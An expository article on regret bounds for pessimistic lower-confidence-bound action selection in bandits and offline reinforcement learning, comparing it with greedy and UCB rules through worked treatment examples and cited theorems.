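# Regret analysis of pessimistic lower-confidence-bound action selection in safe reinforcement learning

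## Regret, confidence bounds and the two ways to choose a worse action

Pessimistic action selection is a way of choosing among options whose average rewards are uncertain. A learner estimates each option's average reward from past tries, subtracts a margin that is larger for options with fewer tries, and takes the option with the highest result. This result is a lower confidence bound (LCB), meaning that the true average is very probably above it, and the method is called the LCB rule. It is used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make better choices from the rewards they bring. Researchers use it mostly when a bad choice has serious consequences, or when the learner has only old records and cannot run new experiments.

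The regret of such a rule is the reward a learner can expect to lose over a run of choices, compared with taking the best option every time. The LCB rule has an optimistic counterpart, the UCB (upper confidence bound) rule, which adds the margin instead of subtracting it. *Tiered Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes this change of sign as the only difference between the two. It determines which mistakes a learner makes and whether later data correct them.

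### Counting the cost of worse actions

The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit, named after a row of slot machines, or one-armed bandits, that look alike but pay differently. In the basic version in Slivkins's *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), a learner has A actions, also called arms, and T rounds. In each round it takes one action and receives a reward between 0 and 1, drawn from a fixed distribution for that action. The learner sees only this reward, not the rewards the other actions would have given. Medical trials were the original application, with treatments as the actions and health outcomes as the rewards.

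Action i has average reward μᵢ, and the best action has average reward μ⋆. The gap Δᵢ = μ⋆ − μᵢ is how much worse action i is than the best action. The pull count Nᵢ(T) is the number of times the learner takes action i in T rounds.

Suppose three treatments cure 70, 60 and 40 percent of patients. A doctor who does not know these rates gives the first treatment to 850 patients, the second to 100 and the third to 50. The expected number of cures is 595 + 60 + 20 = 675. If all 1,000 had received the first treatment, it would have been 700, so the regret is 25. The regret can also be found by adding up the expected loss for each patient. Compared with the first treatment, the second loses 0.1 expected cures per patient and the third loses 0.3, so the total is 100 × 0.1 + 50 × 0.3 = 25.

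The general formula takes the same step. Let aₜ be the action in round t. Regret is the sum of the gaps the learner incurs, round after round:

R(T) = E[ Σₜ (μ⋆ − μ(aₜ)) ] = E[ Σₜ Δ(aₜ) ]

Every round with action i adds the same amount, Δᵢ, and there are Nᵢ(T) such rounds. Grouping the rounds by action gives

R(T) = Σᵢ Δᵢ · E[Nᵢ(T)]

The definition uses average rewards rather than the rewards the learner happened to get. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that this removes the noise and ensures regret is never negative. Choosing the worst treatment for a patient therefore adds three tenths to the regret even if the patient recovers.

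With this decomposition, regret analysis comes down to counting how often the learner takes each worse action. The best action has a gap of zero, so it adds no regret. If the learner keeps taking a worse action in a fixed share of rounds, its regret grows in proportion to T. Researchers call this linear regret and regard it as failure because the average loss per round never shrinks to zero. When the learner chooses only once, the relevant quantity is simple regret, the expected gap of the action it picks.

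### Confidence widths and the clean event

A learner estimates the true mean reward μᵢ of action i by mᵢ, the average of the rewards it has seen from that action. The error of this estimate is eᵢ = mᵢ − μᵢ. Hoeffding's inequality, as stated in *Expected Sample Complexity in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026), bounds the probability of a large error. For n independent rewards between 0 and 1, the probability that mᵢ exceeds μᵢ by x or more is at most exp(−2nx²). The same bound applies to the probability that mᵢ falls below μᵢ by x or more.

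To turn this into a margin, fix the failure probability first and solve for x. Slivkins's choice is

bᵢ = √(2 log T / Nᵢ)

Substituting the confidence width bᵢ for x gives exp(−4 log T), which is 1/T⁴, or 2/T⁴ for both directions together. The width is inversely proportional to the square root of the pull count, so halving it takes four times the data. In the example with T = 1,000, the width is about 0.13 after 850 patients, 0.37 after 100 and 0.53 after 50. The width after 100 patients is nearly four times the gap between the two better treatments.

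Hoeffding's inequality applies to a number of samples fixed in advance, but the number of times a learner takes an action depends on the rewards it has seen. In Slivkins's example, a learner takes an action twice and takes it a third time only if both rewards were zero, so the rewards behind a given count are no longer a fair sample. To handle this, he imagines a tape of T rewards for each action, all drawn before the first round. The j-th time the learner takes an action, it receives the reward in the j-th cell of that action's tape. Hoeffding's inequality then applies to the first j cells for every j. There are at most A·T combinations of action and count, so their failure probabilities add up to at most A·T · 2/T⁴, which is below 2/T² as long as there are fewer actions than rounds.

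With probability at least 1 − 2/T², every true average lies within its confidence interval in every round, that is, |eᵢ| ≤ bᵢ for all actions. The rest of an argument can assume this event, called the clean event, and ignore probability. If it fails, the learner loses at most T, so this case adds at most T · 2/T² = 2/T to expected regret, which is negligible (0.002 of a cure in the example). Slivkins notes that this method usually gives worse constants than a more careful calculation would.

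The width can be narrower when the learner chooses once from a fixed set of records, because the bounds then have to hold for A averages at a single moment. For a chosen failure probability δ, a width of √(log(2A/δ) / (2Nᵢ)) suffices. Chen and colleagues assume rewards with Gaussian noise instead of bounded rewards and get a width of the same form with different constants.

### What must be true when a rule picks the worse action

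Suppose the LCB rule takes action i although another action, ⋆, is better. Then action i had at least as high a score:

mᵢ − bᵢ ≥ m⋆ − b⋆

Replace each estimate by the true average plus its error, so that mᵢ = μᵢ + eᵢ and m⋆ = μ⋆ + e⋆, and move the averages to one side:

Δᵢ ≤ (eᵢ − bᵢ) + (b⋆ − e⋆)

The first bracket is how far the worse action's score exceeds its true value, and the second is how far the best action's score falls below its true value. Together they must be at least as large as the gap, so the learner chooses the worse action only if it scores that action too high or the best action too low.

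On the clean event, eᵢ is at most bᵢ, so the first bracket is at most zero and no action's lower confidence bound exceeds its true value. The second bracket can be as large as 2b⋆, with b⋆ from the penalty and up to another b⋆ from an estimate that is too low. Hence Δᵢ ≤ 2b⋆, which is the bound that Chen and colleagues derive for a single choice from past data. This bound does not depend on bᵢ, the width for the action the learner picked.

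The UCB rule reverses the signs of the b terms. If it takes action i, then mᵢ + bᵢ ≥ m⋆ + b⋆, and the same substitution gives Δᵢ ≤ (eᵢ + bᵢ) − (e⋆ + b⋆). On the clean event, the best action's score is at least its true value, so e⋆ + b⋆ ≥ 0 and Δᵢ ≤ eᵢ + bᵢ ≤ 2bᵢ. The greedy rule compares the raw estimates, which gives Δᵢ ≤ eᵢ − e⋆, and this is at most bᵢ + b⋆ on the same event.

| Rule | Score of action i | If the rule takes i over the best action |
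|---|---|---|
| LCB | mᵢ − bᵢ | Δᵢ ≤ 2b⋆ |
| Greedy | mᵢ | Δᵢ ≤ bᵢ + b⋆ |
| UCB | mᵢ + bᵢ | Δᵢ ≤ 2bᵢ |

All of these are cases of one formula. For a score mᵢ + c·bᵢ, with c between −1 and 1, the gap is at most (1 + c)bᵢ + (1 − c)b⋆. Lowering c makes this bound depend less on the width of the chosen action and more on the width of the best action. The three rules can choose differently only when pull counts differ, because equal counts give every action the same width, and adding or subtracting the same width doesn't change the ranking.

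Suppose the treatment with a 70 percent cure rate has been tried on 850 patients and has an estimate of exactly 0.70, while the treatment with a 60 percent cure rate has been tried on 100 patients and, by chance, has an estimate of 0.72. The greedy rule picks the worse treatment. The LCB rule compares the lower bounds, 0.57 and 0.35, and picks the better one. The UCB rule compares the upper bounds, 0.83 and 1.09, and also picks the worse treatment, but it gains another observation of the treatment with the more uncertain estimate.

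If the patient numbers are swapped and both estimates are exactly right, the greedy and UCB rules take the better treatment. The LCB rule takes the worse one, because the better treatment's lower bound is 0.70 − 0.37 = 0.33 and the worse treatment's is 0.60 − 0.13 = 0.47. Since e⋆ and eᵢ are both zero, the penalty causes the whole mistake. Noise is about equally likely to push an estimate up or down, but the penalty always pushes it down, so the LCB rule can reject a good action that has rarely been tried even when its estimate is accurate.

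### Why the optimist's mistakes run out

The UCB bound contains its own remedy. Whenever the learner wrongly takes action i, the pull count Nᵢ rises and bᵢ falls, and the mistake is possible only while 2bᵢ is at least Δᵢ. Inserting the width gives

Δᵢ ≤ 2√(2 log T / Nᵢ), and therefore Nᵢ ≤ 8 log T / Δᵢ²

with one more pull to allow for the last mistake. Bubeck (2016), in *bandit theory part i*, puts the argument the other way round: once the learner has taken a worse action 8 log T / Δᵢ² times, that action's upper bound lies below μ⋆, the best action's upper bound lies above it, and the worse action cannot win again.

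Multiplying the number of times each action is chosen by its gap, then summing over actions, gives a regret of about Σᵢ 8 log T / Δᵢ. *Achieving Fairness in the Stochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problem* (2019) gives the full bound for UCB1, the standard form of the rule, which adds a constant equal to (1 + π²/3) times the sum of the gaps. A smaller gap makes the bound larger because, although a slightly worse treatment adds little regret per patient, the number of patients needed to detect the difference grows faster than the regret per patient shrinks.

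At T = 1,000, the bound is useless for the 60 percent treatment because it allows 5,526 mistaken pulls, more than the number of rounds. At a million rounds, it allows about 11,050 pulls of that treatment and 1,230 of the 40 percent one, for a total regret of roughly 1,470, compared with 100,000 if everybody received the 60 percent treatment.

When the gaps may be arbitrarily small, a bound that doesn't depend on them is more informative. For any threshold ε, actions with gaps below ε add at most εT to the regret in total, and each of the others adds on the order of log T / ε. Choosing ε to balance these two contributions gives regret of order √(A·T·log T).

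No learner can do much better than UCB, either in the worst case or in how regret depends on the gaps. Slivkins proves that for any fixed number of rounds T, every algorithm has regret of order √(A·T) on some problem. His construction gives one action an average reward of (1 + ε)/2 and all the others ½. Identifying the better action takes on the order of 1/ε² pulls of each action, and setting ε near √(A/T) makes the regret from this search as large as possible. A second lower bound, which depends on the gaps, goes back to Lai and Robbins in 1985. The lecture notes *Multi-armed bandits and beyond* state that any "reasonable" algorithm takes each worse action at least on the order of log T / Δᵢ² times once T is large. UCB's pull counts match this up to a constant, and Slivkins reports that successive analyses brought the constant for UCB1 down to the best possible value. Huang and colleagues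 also cite a logarithmic lower bound for online learners in richer problems.

A "reasonable" learner here is a consistent one, meaning that its regret grows more slowly than any positive power of T on every problem in the class. This excludes a learner that always takes action 1, which has no regret when action 1 is the best but linear regret otherwise. A learner that tries the worse actions less often than the bound requires must therefore incur heavy losses on some other problem. Because online learning requires some exploration of worse actions, a pessimistic rule that avoids them must get its information from another source, or it will sometimes fail badly.

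Under the LCB rule, a learner without outside data can keep choosing a worse action i until the run ends. The inequality Δᵢ ≤ 2b⋆ depends on the confidence width of the best action, which the learner is not taking. Pulling action i again leaves N⋆ and b⋆ unchanged but shrinks bᵢ, which tends to raise action i's score and make the learner more likely to choose it again.

The greedy rule lies between the two. Its bound, bᵢ + b⋆, has one part that shrinks with each mistaken pull and one that does not, and the second part is enough to let regret grow linearly with T. In her lecture slides *Multi-Armed Bandits*, Emilie Kaufmann considers two actions that pay 1 or 0, with averages μ₁ > μ₂, and a learner that tries each once and is greedy from then on. With probability (1 − μ₁)μ₂, the better action pays 0 on its only trial and the worse one pays 1. The worse action's average then stays above zero,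 so the learner never returns to the better one. Regret is therefore at least (1 − μ₁)·μ₂·(μ₁ − μ₂)·(T − 1). For cure rates of 70 and 60 percent, this is 0.018 per patient, or 18,000 over a million patients, compared with a UCB bound of about 1,105 for the same pair.

### A lemma about maximizing the wrong function

On this showing pessimism looks like a poor idea. The case for it is strongest when the learner cannot gather more data, and Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, state the reason in a form that covers much more than bandits. Someone wants the candidate x that maximizes a true objective f but can only see a proxy f̂, and so picks the candidate x̂ with the highest proxy score. Let x⋆ be the true best. Then

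f(x⋆) − f(x̂) ≤ minₓ { [f(x⋆) − f(x)] + [f(x) − f̂(x)] } + maxₓ { f̂(x) − f(x) }

(The paper writes infimum and supremum, to allow for infinitely many candidates.) The proof takes a few lines. For any candidate x, the loss on the left equals

[f(x⋆) − f̂(x)] + [f̂(x) − f̂(x̂)] + [f̂(x̂) − f(x̂)]

The middle bracket is at most zero because x̂ has the highest proxy score. The last bracket is the overestimation of x̂, which cannot exceed the largest overestimation of any candidate. The first bracket equals (f(x⋆) − f(x)) + (f(x) − f̂(x)). Since the inequality holds for every x, we can choose the x that minimizes this sum.

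The minimum term in the bound is small if at least one good candidate has a score that is not far too low. The maximum term is small only if no candidate has a score that is far too high, so one serious overestimate among thousands of harmless entries can be enough to cause a bad choice.

The bound is also tight, meaning that no smaller expression in the same quantities would be correct in general. Take two options worth 0 and 1, and a proxy that scores both as 1. The minimum is 0 and the maximum is 1, so the permitted loss is 1, and the decision-maker loses exactly that if the tie goes to the worthless option. (The paper's appendix sends the tie to the good option by mistake, which makes the loss zero.)

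Buckman and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example in which each of 1,000 actions gives a reward of 0 or 1. The first action has a true average reward of 0.99 and has been observed 10,000 times. Each of the other 999 has a true average of 0.01 and has been observed once. The probability that at least one of those single observations is a 1 is about 0.99996. Any such action has an observed average of 1, and the first action's is almost certainly lower, so the greedy rule almost always chooses an action whose true average is 0.01. For the LCB rule with a failure probability of 5 percent, the one-choice width is about 2.3 after one observation and 0.023 after 10,000. An action whose single observation is a 1 therefore scores about −1.3, while the first action scores about 0.97, so the LCB rule chooses the first action.

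More data on the better action would not have helped the greedy rule. Chen and colleagues prove this for two actions worth 1 and 0 with Gaussian noise, where the data contain one observation of the worse action and N − 1 of the better one. The greedy rule's expected loss is at least 0.075, however large N is. In the table's terms, b⋆ goes to zero as N grows, but bᵢ does not change.

Applied to the LCB rule, where the proxy is mᵢ − bᵢ, the lemma returns the earlier inequality and improves on it. On the clean event there is no overestimation, the maximum is at most zero, and only the minimum remains:

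loss ≤ minᵢ (Δᵢ + 2bᵢ)

Setting i to the best action gives 2b⋆ again, but another action may give a smaller bound. In the noiseless example where the LCB rule chose wrongly, 2b⋆ is 0.74, while the second treatment, with a gap of 0.10 and 850 patients, gives 0.10 + 0.26, or about 0.36. A cautious learner can therefore keep its loss small without good data on the best action if it has good data on one that is nearly as good. The bound only limits the size of the loss, however, and losing 0.10 per round is still linear regret if the learner keeps choosing the same way.

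Pessimism reduces the risk of choosing a bad action because its value was overestimated, but increases the risk of rejecting a good one because its value was underestimated. Buckman and colleagues write their penalty as α times the uncertainty, with α between 0 (greedy) and 1 (a full lower bound). Their guarantee multiplies the uncertainty of the one good candidate by 1 + α and the largest uncertainty among all candidates by 1 − α, which matches the earlier formula with c = −α. They say that the best α generally lies between the extremes. They also point out that subtracting one large constant from every score gives a valid lower bound but achieves nothing, because underestimation grows by the same amount that overestimation falls. A useful penalty therefore has to differ between actions that the data cover well and those that they cover badly.

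### States, policies and what "safe" means

A Markov decision process (MDP) extends the bandit problem by letting an action affect the learner's later options. It consists of states, actions, a reward for each state-action pair, and probabilities for the next state given the current state and action. A bandit is an MDP with a single state. In a medical MDP, the state might be the patient's condition and the action a choice of drug. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. Its value is the average total reward from a given starting state, either over an episode of H steps or over an endless run in which later rewards count for less. The gap of an action in a state is the value the learner loses by taking that action and then acting optimally, compared with acting optimally from the start. Regret over K episodes is the sum of the differences between the best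 policy's value and the value of the policy used in each episode.

Overestimation is a larger worry in MDPs because the candidates are whole policies. With 20 states and two actions, there are over a million policies that fix one action per state, and the maximum in the lemma runs over all of them. Buckman and colleagues argue that in most real tasks good policies are rare and the data provide little information about most policies, so a greedy learner will probably overrate several bad policies and select one of them. They do not prove this, but they point to deep reinforcement learning benchmarks, where overestimation is common and tends to go with poor performance.

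"Safe" has two meanings in this literature. The first is limited loss during learning. Huang and colleagues want to spare risk-averse patients or customers the losses from experiments that others are willing to bear, and conservative policy improvement methods change an existing policy only where the new one is very likely to do better. The second is a limit on harmful outcomes, such as injuries or collisions, that the learner must respect even if it could earn more reward by ignoring it. The LCB rule as defined here addresses only the first meaning. The treatment with the highest cure rate may have a side effect that the reward does not record, and a cautious estimate of the cure rate does not limit that side effect. Limiting it requires a separate estimate of the harm, with the upper end of the interval as the cautious value.

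## A learner that always takes the action with the highest lower bound

An online learner that follows the LCB rule with no outside data can get stuck on the worse action even when there are only two. Suppose action A always gives a reward of 0.5, while action B gives 1 with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise, so B's average reward is higher by 0.25. The learner tries each action once and then follows the rule for the rest of T = 10,000 rounds, using the width √(2 log T / N), which is 4.29 after one pull.

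With probability 1/4, B's first reward is 0. The lower bounds are then 0.5 − 4.29 = −3.79 for A and −4.29 for B, so the learner takes A. A's next reward is also 0.5, so its average stays the same, but the width shrinks to 3.03 and A's bound rises to −2.53. A's bound reaches 0.07 after 100 pulls and keeps rising towards 0.5. B's bound stays at −4.29, so the learner never takes B again.

With probability 3/4, B's first reward is 1. B then leads with a bound of −3.29, and its bound never falls back to A's −3.79. Even if every later reward were 0, B's bound after n pulls would be 1/n − 4.29/√n, which is −2.53 after two pulls and rises from there. B's first reward therefore determines which action the learner takes for the rest of the run. Expected regret is 0.25 for the single trial of A plus 1/4 × 0.25 × (T − 2), or about T/16. At T = 10,000 that is 625.

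Under the UCB rule, the same unlucky start adds very little regret. The upper bounds are 4.79 for A and 4.29 for B, so the learner takes A once more. A's bound then drops to 3.53, and the learner returns to B in the fourth round. *Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis* (2025) proves that optimistic rules in general correct themselves this way.

At T = 10,000, the clean event has probability at least 1 − 2/T², or 0.99999998, and the general UCB bound of 8 log T / Δ is 295. Since A's estimate has no error, a mistake here requires Δ ≤ b rather than Δ ≤ 2b, and the bound falls to about 74. At a million rounds, the LCB rule loses 62,500 and UCB loses at most 111. The constants matter at shorter horizons. The version in Chen and colleagues, built for noisier rewards, is 10 log(T²/δ) / Δ. With δ = 0.05, it gives 857 at T = 10,000, which is too loose to show any advantage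 for UCB.

### How the two errors develop

In the example, the learner underestimates B, a good action, and the error lasts because only pulling B could correct it. When the learner overestimates a bad action, it pulls that action and observes its rewards, but correcting the estimate does not always change the learner's choice.

Suppose B is replaced with action C, which gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.25 and 0 otherwise, so A is now the better action. With probability 1/4, C's first reward is 1 and the learner takes C. C's average reward soon falls towards 0.25, so the overestimate disappears. But C's confidence width also shrinks, and its lower bound climbs towards 0.25, while A's stays at −3.79 because A has been tried only once. The learner therefore keeps taking C even though its estimate of C is almost exact, and expected regret is again about T/16. For the learner to switch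 to A, A's lower bound would have to be above 0.25, which takes about 295 observations of A.

The long-run guarantee is therefore weak. Every abandoned action has a frozen lower bound, and the learner settles on an action whose true average is at least as high as the highest frozen bound. If the frozen bounds are all very low, the learner could settle on almost any action.

The greedy rule fails differently from the LCB rule. Against C it recovers, because C's average eventually drops below 0.5 and the learner then moves to A for good. Its expected regret there is about 0.5 in total (with ties going to C). In the original example it does slightly worse than the LCB rule. It gets stuck on A if B's first reward is 0, or if B's first reward is 1 but its average later drops below 0.5. The number of ones minus the number of zeros is a random walk that steps up with probability 3/4, so starting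 from 1 it reaches −1 with probability (1/3)² = 1/9. The greedy rule therefore fails with probability 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/9 = 1/3 and has expected regret of about T/12. The penalty keeps the LCB learner on whichever action gets ahead first, which helps if that action is the better one.

### A penalty that grows with time

A learner that doesn't know T in advance often uses log t in the width, where t is the current round. This helps UCB return to neglected actions, because an action's upper bound rises slowly until the learner tries it again. Under the LCB rule, a neglected action's lower bound falls instead, which makes the learner less likely to return to it. In the first example, B's lower bound would fall from −3.03 at round 100 to −4.29 at round 10,000, with no new evidence against B.

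The growing penalty can even cancel the benefit of good data. Suppose A has 400 observations averaging 0.5, and the alternative is C, whose true average is 0.25. At round 10,000, A's lower bound is 0.285, which is above C's true average, so a learner that had switched to C would return to A. From about round 268,000, A's lower bound is below 0.25, and C's lower bound can stay above it.

Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025), in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, keep a neglected action's lower bound from sinking by using the highest value the bound has reached so far. The bound doesn't rise either, so B stays neglected, and a bound that was once too high by chance stays too high.

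### How much starting data would help

The two-action example starts from one observation of each action. Sentenac and colleagues allow any amount and show that the loss remains linear in T. Let n be the number of starting observations of the action that has the fewest, and K the number of actions. Their Proposition 1 bounds the expected regret of the LCB rule on the worst problem for those starting counts:

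min(0.07T, 0.15T/√n) ≤ worst-case regret ≤ T·√(2 log(K/δ) / n) + 2T²δ

The lower bound on regret comes from a single hard instance. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The best action has only n observations, and its rewards are normally distributed with variance 1 and mean 0.5 + 1/√n (capped at 1). All the others always give 0. The best action's starting average has a standard deviation of 1/√n, so without the cap its mean is one standard deviation above 0.5, and the starting average falls below 0.5 with probability about 0.159. When that happens, the steady action has the higher average and at least as many observations, so it has the higher lower confidence bound, and the run continues as it did with A and B. The learner therefore loses 1/√n per round with probability above 0.15. When n is below 4, the cap holds the gap at 0.5, which produces the 0.07T.

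The upper bound follows from the earlier inequality Δᵢ ≤ 2b⋆, because the best action never has fewer than n observations. The final term covers the failure of the clean event. Both bounds grow in proportion to T and shrink as 1/√n, and in that sense they nearly match, but the constants are far apart: with two actions, T = 10,000 and δ = 1/T², the main term of the upper bound is 41 times the lower one. (The two halves also assume different noise. The width is right for rewards between 0 and 1, and the hard instance's normal rewards would need one twice as large.)

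Reducing 0.15T/√n to the order of √T takes on the order of T starting observations of every action, so the learner would need about as much data before it starts as it will collect while running. UCB achieves order √T, up to logarithmic factors, with no starting data.

That is the worst case, where the gap is chosen to be just too small for the data to reveal. For a fixed pair of actions, starting data reduce regret much faster. If the learner begins with ten observations each of A and B, B's average has only a 2 percent chance of being below 0.5. Regret is then about 0.005T, or 49 over 10,000 rounds, which is less than UCB's bound of 74. Over a million rounds it is 4,900, and UCB again has far lower regret.

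### Customers who choose for themselves

The same failure can occur when no algorithm chooses the actions. Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, study customers who arrive one at a time, read all earlier reviews, pick one of two products and leave a review. Each wants the best product for themselves and has no interest in experimenting for later customers. A customer may estimate a product's quality as any value within √(η/N) of its average rating, where N is the product's number of reviews and η sets the width of the range. Optimists use the top of this range and pessimists use the bottom.

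For any mixture of such customers with a fixed η, there is a probability of at least order e^(−O(η)) that nobody ever picks the better product. Enough optimism can avoid this failure. When η grows like log T, the bound becomes vacuous, and optimists with that η are following UCB. However pessimistic customers are, and even if their degrees of pessimism differ, the lower bound on the failure probability is the same as for people who go by the average rating. This bound is of order 1/√n if both products start with n reviews and the gap between them is below the order of 1/√n.

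The proof combines two independent events. The better product's n starting reviews average below some level q₁, and the worse product's running average never drops below a slightly higher level q₂. As long as nobody has bought the better product, its score is at most q₁ − √(η/n). The worse product has at least n reviews, so its penalty is no larger and its score is at least q₂ − √(η/n). The penalty terms in these two bounds are equal, so customers keep choosing the worse product however small the gap between q₂ and q₁. If customers might be optimistic about the better product, q₂ must exceed q₁ by more than 2√(η/n). This larger gap is less likely, which accounts for the factor e^(−O(η)).

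When the gap is about 1/√n, this loss is of order T/n, smaller than the T/√n in Sentenac and colleagues' hard instance. But the second action in their instance has a steady reward, so its average can't fall by chance, whereas this result covers every pair of products whose ratings are random and whose average rewards are not too close to 0 or 1.

The theorem from Banihashem and colleagues also requires many starting reviews. They set negative lower bounds to zero, so with few reviews both products tie at zero, and breaking the tie at random acts as exploration. In the example with A and B at T = 10,000, B's bound would usually become positive after about 35 pulls and A's only after 74, so the learner would normally end up with B. The theorem excludes this case by requiring at least 64η/c² + 1/c starting reviews, where all average rewards lie between c and 1 − c. For the width in the example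 and c = 0.25, that is nearly 19,000 per product, so at realistic sizes the result supports the mechanism more strongly than the specific numbers.

A few optimists are enough to prevent the high regret that pessimists incur on their own. If each customer is an optimist with probability q, regret is at most of order T·e^(−Ω(η)) + η/q for a given pair of products. The optimists keep buying the better product until it has on the order of η/Δ² reviews. By then even a pessimist's score for it is high, and the other customers cannot choose the worse product many more times. The pessimists do well here because they use information from the optimists' purchases.

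### When a neglected action reveals itself

A learner can stay with A because A's rewards would look the same in a world where B really is worse. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, call such a world a decoy, meaning a possible set of average rewards in which the learner's current action is best and has the same average reward as in reality. They prove that the greedy rule gets stuck with positive probability when a decoy exists and the learner starts with one observation per action. When no decoy exists, the rule's regret is logarithmic.

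If the learner knew that the averages of A and B add up to 1.25, there would be no decoy, because learning that A averages 0.5 would also tell it that B averages 0.75. Any algorithm that drops an action once the data show with confidence that it is worse would then succeed, and a pessimistic one could too if it used that knowledge. Such cases are uncommon. Slivkins and colleagues find that the greedy rule fails on almost all problems where, for example, rewards are a linear function of the action's features. The greedy rule can succeed when the learner sees information about each customer before choosing and that information varies between customers, because different customers then lead it to different actions.

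### Pessimism with randomized policies

Problems with such information are called contextual bandits. *Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits* (Girard, Bibaut and colleagues, 2025) proves low regret for a learner that is pessimistic in every round of such a problem. The learner chooses among policies that assign a probability to each action in each context. To estimate how a candidate policy π would have done, it reweights past rewards by π(a|x)/πₛ(a|x), the probability of action a in context x under π divided by its probability under the policy used in round s. It caps very large weights, subtracts a penalty that grows with the weights' distance from 1, and picks the policy with the highest result. A policy identical to those already used has weights of exactly 1 and almost no penalty, so the pessimism favours policies close to past ones.

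For a policy class with finitely many parameters, regret grows as log² T in the best case and otherwise roughly as T^((1−β)/(2−β)), where β is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the problem. With β = ½, this is T^(1/3). Regret grows faster for richer classes.

Two conditions make this possible. First, the class must not be too complex when measured by the logarithms of its probabilities, which in practice excludes policies that give some action zero probability. The second condition compares each policy π in the class with the best one, π⋆. The variance of π⋆(a|x)/π(a|x), with actions drawn from π, must be at most a constant C times the β-th power of how much worse π is than π⋆.

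The exploration comes from these restrictions on the class. Rewards span a range of 1, so the variance is at most C. If π⋆ always takes one action a⋆ in each context, the variance equals the average of 1/π(a⋆|x), minus 1. That average is therefore at most 1 + C for every policy the learner could choose, so none of them can make the best action very rare. This holds if the variance is defined as a χ² divergence, as in Girard and colleagues' work, which is infinite if π never takes a⋆. If it were computed only from actions that π does take, it would be zero in that case. Girard and colleagues write that their theorem needs no overlap assumption. It does not require a minimum probability for every action, but it does require the learner to keep trying the actions that π⋆ takes.

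In the two-action example, suppose every policy must give each action a probability of at least 5 percent. A learner that wrongly prefers A still takes B about 500 times in 10,000 rounds, and B's estimate recovers. If the policy class contained only "always A" and "always B", a learner that started with "always A" would never get data on B.

The regret bound leaves out the loss caused by the randomness, because Girard and colleagues compare the learner with the best policy in the class. With a 5 percent minimum, even that policy takes A in one round out of 20. Compared with always taking B, it loses 0.0125 per round, or 125 over 10,000 rounds, and the loss grows linearly with T. A lower minimum reduces this loss, but the learner then takes longer to correct its estimate of B.

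## One choice from logged data

A hospital that picks one treatment from its past records faces a simpler problem than an online learner. The relevant measure is simple regret, because the hospital chooses only once. A mistake cannot lead to further mistakes, but no later data can correct it. Gathering information has no value because the hospital will never use it.

### One lucky record

The greedy rule does badly here when some actions have few records. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) describes a log in which the best action always pays 1/2 and accounts for most of the records. Every other action pays 1 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise, and appears rarely. If one of these actions appears once and happens to pay 1, it has the highest average in the log.

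Suppose the steady action has 1,000 records averaging 0.5 and the lucky action has a single record of 1. With two actions and a failure probability of 5 percent, the one-choice width is 0.047 for the steady action and 1.48 for the lucky one.

| Rule | Score of the steady action | Score of the lucky action | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| LCB | 0.45 | −0.48 | 0 |
| UCB | 0.55 | 2.48 | 0.25 |

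The UCB rule would choose the rare action even if its one record were a 0, because its upper bound would still be 1.48. For logs with these counts, the UCB rule always loses 0.25, the greedy rule loses 0.25 in a quarter of them, and the LCB rule loses nothing. The LCB rule would choose the rare action only if that action had at least eight records. With exactly eight, all of them would have to be 1, which happens in about one log in 65,000. The greedy rule chooses the rare action in 2.7 percent of logs with eight records of it.

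The greedy rule does worse with more rare actions, as in Buckman and colleagues' example with 1,000 actions. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove a theorem about this effect using N³ actions, where N is the number of records. About 91 percent of the records are of the best action, yet the greedy rule can lose nearly 0.3 on average for every N from 500 upwards. The theorem requires the number of actions to grow with the log, so it applies to logs that are small relative to the number of actions, even if they contain many records. If the set of actions is fixed and the logging policy sometimes takes each of them, every action eventually collects enough records and the greedy rule's error goes to zero.

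### Coverage and the bound for the LCB rule

Rashidinejad and colleagues measure the quality of a log by how often it contains the best action. If the logging policy takes the best action with probability q⋆, independently for each record, coverage is C* = 1/q⋆. C* is 1 if the log contains only the best action, 10 if the best action makes up a tenth of the records, and 1,000 if the logging policy chooses evenly among 1,000 actions. The definition puts no condition on the other actions, whereas much of the earlier theory required the log to cover all of them, including those no sensible policy would take.

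The bound for the LCB rule combines the inequality Δᵢ ≤ 2b⋆ with a count of how often the best action appears. The first step is to show that the clean event, in which every action's true average is within its width of the estimate, has probability at least 1 − δ. The logging policy chose its actions without regard to the rewards in the log, so each action's rewards are a fair sample once the counts are known. Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies without the reward tape that the online proof needed. An action that never appears gets an estimate of 0 and a width of 1, which covers any average between 0 and 1.

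The number of records of the best action in the log, N⋆, has expected value N/C*, but the actual count may be lower. A Chernoff bound, which limits how far a count of independent events is likely to fall below its expected value, shows that N⋆ is below N/(2C*) with probability at most exp(−N/(8C*)). This probability is at most δ if N ≥ 8C* log(1/δ).

When both conditions hold, substituting the count into the width gives

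loss ≤ 2b⋆ = 2√(log(2A/δ) / (2N⋆)) ≤ 2√(C* log(2A/δ) / N)

The probability that either condition fails is at most 2δ, and the loss is then at most 1. Setting δ = 1/N, the expected loss is at most

2√(C* log(2NA) / N) + 2/N

which is of order √(C* log(N·A)/N). For Gaussian noise, Chen and colleagues follow the same steps and get 4√(C* log(4A/δ)/N) with probability at least 1 − δ.

With 10 treatments, 10,000 records and the best treatment in a fifth of them, the bound is 0.16. Raising the number of treatments to 1,000 with the same share increases the bound only to 0.18. With 10 treatments, cutting the share to a twentieth doubles the bound to 0.31. The guarantee holds even if C* is unknown, because the selection rule doesn't use it.

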